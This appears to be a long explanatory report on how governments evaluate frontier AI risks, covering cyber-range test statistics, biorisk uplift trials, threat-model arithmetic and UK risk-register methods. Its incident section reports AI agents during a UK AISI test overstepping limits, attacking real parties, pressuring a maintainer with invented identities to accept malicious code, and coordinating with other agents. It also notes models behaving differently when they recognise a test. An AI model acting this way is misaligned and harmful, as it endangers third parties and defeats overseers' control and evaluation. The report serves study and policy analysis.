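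When every run fails, the arithmetic is simpler. If p is the true chance of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After ten failures in ten runs, p, the upper limit on the model's success rate, is about 26%, so a model that succeeds one time in four could still fail ten times in a row. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% at one end, whereas the intervals in the table leave 2.5% at each end. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It falls to about 3% after a hundred failures in a row and to about 1% after three hundred.

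Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try again. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, provided the failures do not alert the defenders.

More runs would narrow the intervals, and the computing is not necessarily expensive. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a hundred runs would cost about $8,500, and thirty successes would put the true rate between roughly 21% and 40%. A newer model may cost more, and long runs occupy machines and staff for days. But the expense would be justified for a result that might lead a government to restrict a model. UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise.

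Running a test more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would not show how well the model would do against a security team.

### Zero Energy, a harder simulation

By the end of 2026, models had also solved a much better protected network. UK AISI spent five months building a simulation called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The results came out on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success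 rate above roughly 74%, a bound that can be read in the same way as the intervals in the table.

The Last Ones contained weaknesses left for attackers to find, but its designers planted no attack route in Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a fictional research company with three separately administered parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part. They designed experiments to test hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

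Some of the test's conditions favoured the models. A misconfigured router let them reach internal services that UK AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start, although the models still had no login credentials. No security team monitored the network, some built-in Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. In the next version, UK AISI will correct the router error and test separately what a model can do from outside and inside the network.

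Other differences from real life may have made the task harder. The simulated network was small, with no real users and none of the neglected old systems that most organisations accumulate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on cyber defence, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The test could therefore overstate or understate what a model can do against a real network, and the lack of a security team is probably the most important difference.

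### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

Once testers have ruled out cheating, a model's success on a task is solid evidence that it has the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound, because the model can do at least what it did. A single success is enough to refute the claim that the model cannot do the task as set, but nobody can be sure how well the ability carries over to a different task. A failure shows only that the model did not manage the task with the tools, time and attempts it was given.

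Misleading failures often result from weak elicitation. UK AISI normally caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks, which takes a human expert at least eight hours. When the testers removed the cap, the model solved that task on every attempt.

A task may also fail to measure the skill it is meant to test. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. When Mythos Preview failed it in April, UK AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office part of the network.

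A negative result can also become outdated, because developers keep improving a model after outsiders have tested it. After its first report, UK AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, although no new product had come out in between. A government that tests a model only once, before release, may therefore be relying on a result for a version no longer in use.

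Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently from the way it would behave in real use.

Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on the test. Irregular, a private company that tests the security of AI models, examined the model in September 2026. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. In December, UK AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The findings are compatible because the targets were different and the router error gave the model a better start in Zero Energy than UK AISI had intended. But an official who read only the September result might reasonably have concluded that well-protected networks were safe from this model for now.

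Irregular also measured evasion, at which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. In the same evaluation, GPT-6 Astra's success rate at simulated network attacks was 100%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may therefore be improving faster at breaking into systems than at avoiding detection, and neither of UK AISI's simulations properly tests their ability to avoid detection.

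### CAISI's testing record

CAISI has published results on American and Chinese models. Under its earlier name, it and UK AISI evaluated two American models before their release: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Three later evaluations cover Chinese models.

The first evaluation was of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and found it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In April 2026 CAISI tested another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and published the results on 1 May in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed so far, but it trailed the leading US models by about eight months on an overall measure of capability, according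 to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July CAISI and UK AISI jointly found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed US models in hacking ability.

A government evaluator can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. But once the weights are public, the evaluator can no longer influence the release, and a result that arrives months later mostly helps people prepare.

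Knowing how many months open models trail closed ones helps governments prepare, because a capability that UK AISI finds today in a restricted American model should be available to anyone after roughly that time. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh, using a lag of four to six months, expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra in hacking to appear during 2027.

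CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months don't necessarily conflict, because CAISI's covers capabilities in general and UK AISI's covers only hacking. Both estimates depend on how well the evaluators elicit each model's abilities. The Decoder notes that UK AISI had not tuned its tests for the open models and may have slightly underestimated them. If so, the real lag is shorter than UK AISI's estimate.

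According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. The government can decline to buy, which gives it leverage that it lacks over a model already released in China.

### UK AISI's test incident

A test of dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

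UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals had prevented it.

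The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from a closed environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve by permitted means. This only partly explains the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. It is unclear when they understood that they were dealing with real people and how far they believed they were in an exercise. UK AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

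Anyone who checked only whether the agents solved the task would have missed all of this, which is a severe example of Kapoor's point. The runs also weren't independent, although success-rate calculations assume they are. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tightening control over internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessing the design of the tests and their environments. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation activity, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It called this the first phase of the work.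 About two months had passed since the incident, which is a long time because a new version of a model can change the results within weeks.

The incident also gave evaluators a new behavior to test. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in a simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The experiment measures propensity rather than capability, and testers can run it responsibly only where the agent cannot reach real people.

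This kind of testing therefore requires secure facilities, as the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July also illustrate. A state evaluator needs networks it can close off, staff who watch the agents as they work, and a way to stop a run immediately. The Australian government has issued guidance on this, *Securing AI testing environments*.

However, securing a test can make it less realistic. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protected outsiders but also denied the models a resource that any real attacker would have. The results may therefore understate what the models could do with internet access.

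## From a capability to a likely harm

A test result covers only part of the threat in the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence. For example, when UK AISI found that a model could attack small, weakly defended networks, it still did not know who would use the model that way, how many real networks are equally weak, or how much harm a successful attack would do.

Biology is where evaluators have worked hardest to fill these gaps. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, models outscore human experts on written virology tests, but no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. The evidence therefore has to come from estimates, tests and experiments with volunteers.

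### A threat model as a chain of probabilities

An analyst can put numbers on a threat model by estimating the chance of each step, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. For a path with n steps, the chance that an attempt ends in harm is

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that someone without training sets out to make and use a biological weapon. All the numbers in this table are invented.

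| Step | Without AI | AI helps with planning | AI also helps in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw up a sound plan | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Obtain materials and equipment | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Do the laboratory work | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Produce enough and release it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All four steps | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 |

Help with planning doubles the overall chance, but the chance stays tiny because 98 of every 100 people who reach the laboratory work fail at it. Even perfect planning help could multiply the overall chance by only 2.5, since no step's chance of success can exceed 100%, while perfect help in the laboratory could multiply it by 50. An evaluator who finds that a model is excellent at planning therefore knows little about the danger until somebody has estimated the other steps.

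The number of people who try also matters. With a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2% without AI, 4% with planning help and 33% with both kinds of help. Transformer points out that people who want to commit such an attack rarely have the biological expertise and resources to do it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people the expertise they lack. If he is right, AI would raise both the number of serious attempts and the chance that each one succeeds.

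The sceptical case also relies on a chain of steps. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, give less than a 1% chance overall, and concludes that the odds stay extremely low even if AI helps with some of them. On her figures, though, if AI made three steps certain, the overall chance would rise from about 0.8% to about 6%. Her conclusion therefore depends on her other argument, that most of the remaining steps are physical, differ from one organism to another and each give a novice far less than a 50% chance of success.

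Chains like these are easy to get wrong. Someone who has managed one difficult laboratory step is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to manage the next. An analyst who multiplies success rates for the general public will miss this and underestimate the danger from the few capable people. A chain for a single route also leaves out that an actor can often retry a failed step, and may hire help or choose an easier weapon when stuck.

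The figures also differ between actors. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can combine that information with skills and equipment they already have. People with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. States may gain least in relative terms, but a modest improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to a hopeless one. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each group.

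A chain can also help a government decide where to intervene. Chan and colleagues describe the commercial manufacture of DNA as a critical control point between a design on a computer and a physical organism. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If such rules halved an attacker's chance of getting past that step, they would also halve the total risk, regardless of how AI had changed the other steps.

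### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

*Marginal risk* is the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An estimate of it depends on which existing tools the evaluator compares the model with.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how a judgment about a model's risk can depend on what the model is compared with. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. But the company also tested twelve other open models, and all of them beat the median expert too, with the lowest scoring 48.3%. Reflection AI concluded that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability was immaterial relative to the open models people could already download.

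The right comparison depends on the decision. A government considering whether to block one release should ask what that release would add, because anyone refused Beam could use another model. A government deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks, or whether open models as a group have become too capable, should compare today's situation with one in which none of these models existed.

Comparing each model only with its latest rivals can also hide a cumulative rise in risk. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 10%, the total rise would be about 160%, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Releasing an open-weight model or specialised software also changes the comparison for every later model. A survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, examined 57 of the most advanced, and classified 61.5% of the potentially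 dangerous ones as fully open-source.

### The trial of 153 novices

An uplift trial measures marginal risk directly, by giving some people an AI model and others only the tools they already had. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 had the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

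Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

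| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core sequence was one person, which chance can easily explain. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of succeeding in all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so very few people complete them all and one or two lucky participants can change the result.

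There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone they had assigned. When they divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the effect was positive.

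The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. In mid-2025, a chatbot did not enable a typical novice to complete this work in eight weeks. According to METR (2026), the result surprised most domain experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also settled much of an old argument about how well novices do without AI, so future trials will have a baseline.

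But the trial cannot rule out an effect that would matter. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have detected this only about 36% of the time. The direct comparison of completion rates is compatible with a ratio as high as 2.62 (coincidentally also the upper limit of the pooled estimate). At that ratio, a completion rate of 6.6% would rise to about 17%. Whether that increase would be alarming depends on how many people try and on the later steps, neither of which the trial measured.

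The participants also never had to set up a laboratory, buy materials or connect the tasks into one continuous project, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But a determined person might spend more than eight weeks on it and learn to use the models better than participants did after four hours of training; 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

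### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The reason the models helped so little affects what we should expect from newer ones. The usual explanation is that the work takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by watching and doing. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If a lack of tacit knowledge is what holds people back, a model that answers written questions better may not help them much more.

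Other evidence suggests that bad advice from the models was also a barrier. The models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. More than half of the group without AI succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on hands-on technique.

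Bad advice is probably the easier of the two problems for developers to fix. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis, which argues that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. A novice would still have to carry out the instructions, but automation may take over some of the handwork. In three laboratory experiments, an OpenAI model wrote scripts that correctly directed a robot to assemble DNA. The trial's result is therefore weak evidence about models released since.

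### Earlier studies and work at a computer

Before this trial, researchers had mostly studied planning. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2023, chatbots took less than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of acquiring them. The exercise caused alarm, but it did not show how much the students could have found with a search engine.

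Two studies then compared people who had AI models with people who did not. OpenAI gave 100 participants either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. RAND had red teams plan attacks with and without AI models and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. Both studies tested only planning, using models much weaker than today's.

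Newer results for work at a computer are very different. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study covering eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, above the 22% average of leading experts. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Part of the gap between the novices and these models may come from differences between the models used, but it also suggests that the novices got much less out of their models than they could have. Uplift could therefore grow simply because people learn to use AI better or leave more of the work to it.

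The 4.16 figure measures the accuracy of answers and the 1.4 figure measures success at physical tasks, so they should not be compared as estimates of the same quantity. They would belong in different rows of the invented chain above.

### Known weapons, novel weapons and the 2026 models

Reflection AI's assessment of Beam includes a small human trial with 2026 models. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria.

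The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes only that neither model offers novices material help.

Even this conclusion is too strong. The trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift in the usual sense. The many zeros suggest that neither model took the typical novice far in five hours. But a threat assessment is largely about exceptional people, and one person in a group of ten did far better than the rest. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. The company is also judging its own product, though it deserves credit for publishing enough detail for others to disagree. It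 says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

Reflection AI chose the 1918 virus partly because scientists have already reconstructed it and described it in the literature. The exercise tested whether AI could help with a known weapon, which requires no new research. A developer can reach a different conclusion about help with a novel weapon. AI that explains established methods mainly affects the threat, by increasing the number of people who could carry them out. If AI helped experts design something new, it could also make the consequences worse and existing defences less useful. A trial with novices provides almost no evidence about this second danger.

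There is less evidence on novel weapons. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers confirmed that it worked. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven leading models could choose and run specialised biological software, an ability that could contribute to such a design. The software normally takes an expert to operate. Many models scored about 80% on questions about which program performs a given function, but all did worse when the questions described a realistic research situation. The models could run two of the programs, though most did so inconsistently.

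Lee and colleagues conclude from this that AI agents may help non-experts use such software and that more targeted tests are warranted. They are right not to claim that the danger has risen by any particular amount, because operating a design program is an early step and their study did not examine the later ones.

### Why trials lag behind the models

Developers could once rule out serious help with biological weapons by showing that a model did worse than experts on written tests, which was quicker than running trials with people. Models now beat the experts on most of these tests, so METR argues that evaluators can no longer rely on the scores for this and need the trials.

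Trials take much longer than the gap between finishing a model and releasing it, which METR puts at days or a few weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the 153 novices were still working. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By December 2026, every model the participants had used was more than a year old.

Finding people who could run the trial was harder than paying for it. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of two leading written tests at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Four staff worked on it for over a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting volunteers. METR thinks a practised team could go faster. It proposes a trial about every six months, which could be funded jointly by companies or run by government AI institutes. Adding another model to a trial already running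 would be fairly cheap. Developers would keep using quick tests for individual releases, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

This plan assumes that a developer can correct a mistake after release. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. An open-weight developer cannot do this for copies people have already downloaded, so for open models the trial would have to happen before release, or the government would have to rely on weaker evidence. METR also expects trials of expert teams working on novel weapons to be much harder. Experts are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the research could be dangerous.

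### What governments know that companies do not

Even a perfect trial would supply only some of the numbers in a threat model. Companies can measure what their models do and how volunteers use them, but they know little about who is trying to build a weapon. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that companies lack the threat intelligence and other classified information that governments may have. They also doubt that companies have much incentive to study what a hostile state might build, because the work is unlikely to be profitable.

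Intelligence about actors can change an assessment even if the AI model stays the same. In the invented example, a hundred attempts gave a 4% chance of at least one success when AI helped only with planning. If an intelligence service had good reason to think only five people were trying, the chance would be about 0.2%. If it knew of one well-funded group with trained staff and a laboratory, the novice figures would not apply to that group, and even a small amount of AI help might be worrying.

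Weapons expertise helps with the steps in the middle of the chain. For the Beam trial, the experts left several key criteria out of their grading scheme because a complete list of what a working plan requires would have been dangerous information. A company that publishes its methods has to accept gaps like this. Government specialists in a classified setting could grade plans against the full list. They might find that a high-scoring plan would fail, or that a low-scoring one had solved the hardest problem.

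Governments may also know more than AI companies about how vulnerable potential targets are. Zelikow and colleagues say evaluators might need, for example, law enforcement information and data collected by government systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that run live networks, so it could compare those networks with UK AISI's hardest simulated one. An AI company usually has no comparable knowledge of hospitals, power grids or laboratories unless its customers run them.

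To use this knowledge, a government has to combine it with access to the model. A US presidential memorandum of October 2024 made the body now called CAISI a hub that could also do classified work with the national security agencies. In Britain, a new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant both to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up medical research, which often uses the same abilities. Zelikow and colleagues think that evaluators should identify a model's risks in the context of its benefits, but that democratic government should decide how to balance the two.

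## How evidence is combined into a judgement

Test results, threat models and intelligence reports often conflict, but a minister needs a single judgement of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident the assessors are. Governments have several ways to reach that judgement. A *national risk register* is a ranked list of dangers, usually scored by likelihood and impact. In intelligence assessments, analysts estimate what hostile people and states intend to do and are able to do. Expert panels check the officials' reasoning, forecasters put probabilities on future events, and scenario writers describe in detail events that have never happened.

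These instruments work best for dangers with a long record, such as floods, but many AI risks have almost no record. Some also involve *deep uncertainty*, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes.

### How Britain scores a danger

Britain has published enough of its method for outsiders to check how it treats AI. In the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which is classified, the government assesses the most serious risks to the country. The National Risk Register is the public version. Its latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. An accompanying booklet, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

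According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each risk has an owner, usually a department, that is responsible for scoring it. The owner writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after leaving out highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks. Experts from industry, universities, charities and government then challenge the assessment.

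The scenario gets two scores from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage, public outrage and damage to the environment. The likelihood score is based on the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
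|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power cut would also have a catastrophic impact, but officials think it is much less likely.

For natural hazards and accidents, the owners can use data and modelling. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, as the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains. They express the result on a yardstick that the British intelligence community uses to match words with percentages. For example, a "remote chance" means 0–5% and "almost certain" means 95–100%, according to The Record.

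The scores are less comparable than they look because accidents are scored over five years and attacks over two. If an accident and an attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any one year, the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. An AI agent that breaks into a government website to finish a research task fits neither category well, because it does what an attacker does although nobody meant any harm.

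### Which AI risks the register leaves out

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) argues that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. It argues that the risks of advanced AI are of this kind. The government's documents only partly support the claim.

The most detailed is an extract from the NSRA's method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. It is undated and probably describes an older edition. To enter the assessment, a risk needed a credible possibility of happening in the next two years. In general this meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or credible evidence that potential attackers had the intent and capability and that the country was vulnerable. The floor was therefore real, but malicious risks had a way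 round it. A plot to misuse an AI model could qualify without anyone estimating its probability. (The extract also gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which must be a slip, since the correct figure is 0.001%.)

The two-year horizon is out of date for accidents, since the 2025 register, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, already scored non-malicious risks over five years. The government has changed the horizon several times. An early version of the assessment looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which examined the 2019 method, describes the public register as covering the next two years. The recent guides explain how officials score a risk but do not repeat the old test for entry, so the minimum for entry may or may not still apply.

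If it has, it probably excludes few of the AI risks that worry people. An annual chance of 1 in 100,000 comes to 0.005% over five years, while the register's lowest band goes up to 0.2%, which is 40 times higher. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts put AI risks well above the floor, in which case the floor is not the reason they are left out.

A more important rule in the extract allowed officials to set a risk aside when there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". They put such risks under review, along with those that were too unlikely. A reader who sees only the final list cannot tell whether officials set a risk aside because they did not know how likely it was or because they knew it was very unlikely, which are very different reasons. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords committee similarly argues that the assessment poorly captures risks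 whose likelihood is difficult to estimate. A member of that committee later said in a debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), that the system was biased against unlikely events with severe consequences.

The UK government also classes AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge like climate change or resistance to antibiotics, and assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Mengesha and colleagues are right about this classification, which the 2026 guide keeps. But the owners of sudden, or *acute*, risks must now give evidence of how AI makes those risks worse. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. AI-assisted hacking can therefore affect the scores for ordinary cyberattacks, but a sudden emergency that an AI system causes on its own has no obvious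 place in these assessments.

The government does consider such emergencies elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) states that the technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. A separate register is better than nothing, but a national register is valuable mainly because it makes officials compare different kinds of danger before they divide up money and attention. Mengesha and colleagues have identified a real gap, although the horizon and the floor explain little of it.

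### The wrong pandemic

The register's best-known failure concerned a risk it included. An influenza pandemic topped the list from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The 2015 edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, warned that pandemic influenza might infect half the population and cause between 20,000 and 750,000 additional deaths. Its estimate for a new infectious disease was around 2,000 infections and 100 deaths.

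Before Covid-19, the government had been advised to expect up to 100 deaths in a coronavirus pandemic, according to Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the Lords committee. By December 2021, when the committee reported, more than 140,000 people had died, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. That was more than 1,400 times the expected maximum for a coronavirus but well within the range for influenza, so officials had a reasonable idea of how bad a pandemic could be but had linked that scale to the wrong disease.

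This mattered more because a plan for influenza did not work for COVID-19. Planners had assumed that it largely would, since both diseases spread quickly through the air. But people without symptoms also spread COVID-19, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the influenza plans had not anticipated this. The government now assesses a range of scenarios for a risk and plans for "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has identified.

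An AI risk could be misjudged the same way. If officials' only AI scenario had involved a hostile state, they might have spent their money watching hostile states. This would have done nothing about the Medicare breach in Australia, where the intruder was an American company's research agent.

### How much a test result should change a judgement

A register records a judgement but gives no rule for revising it when new evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem does:

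P(danger | result) = P(result | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(result)

P(danger) is the *prior*, the probability of danger before the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability in 60% of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of models that don't.

Of a thousand such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The test would catch 120 of the dangerous models and miss 80. It would wrongly flag 40 of the harmless ones and clear 760. A positive result therefore comes from a dangerous model in 120 of 160 cases, or 75%, and a negative result does in 80 of 840 cases, or about 9.5%. A positive result nearly quadruples the officials' initial estimate of 20%, while a negative one only roughly halves it, because the test misses 40% of dangerous models.

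Better elicitation would make a negative result more informative. If the test caught 90% of real dangers, with the same rate of false alarms, a negative result would lower the probability to about 2.6%. Two negative results from the original test would lower it to about 4.2%, but only if the results were independent, which they often aren't. If a model failed the first time because the testers gave it poor tools, it will probably fail again for the same reason.

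People who start from different priors can also agree completely about a test and still disagree about the danger.

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 75% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

An official who initially put the probability that the risk is real at 50% is still more worried after a negative result than an official who started at 2% is after a positive one. Both have reasoned correctly, and more good evidence would eventually make their estimates converge.

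Nobody knows the equivalents of the 60% and the 5% for most AI tests. To measure how often a test catches a dangerous model, evaluators need models that other evidence has already shown to be dangerous. Trials with human volunteers can provide that evidence for some biological tasks, but nothing comparable exists for the permanent loss of control over an AI system.

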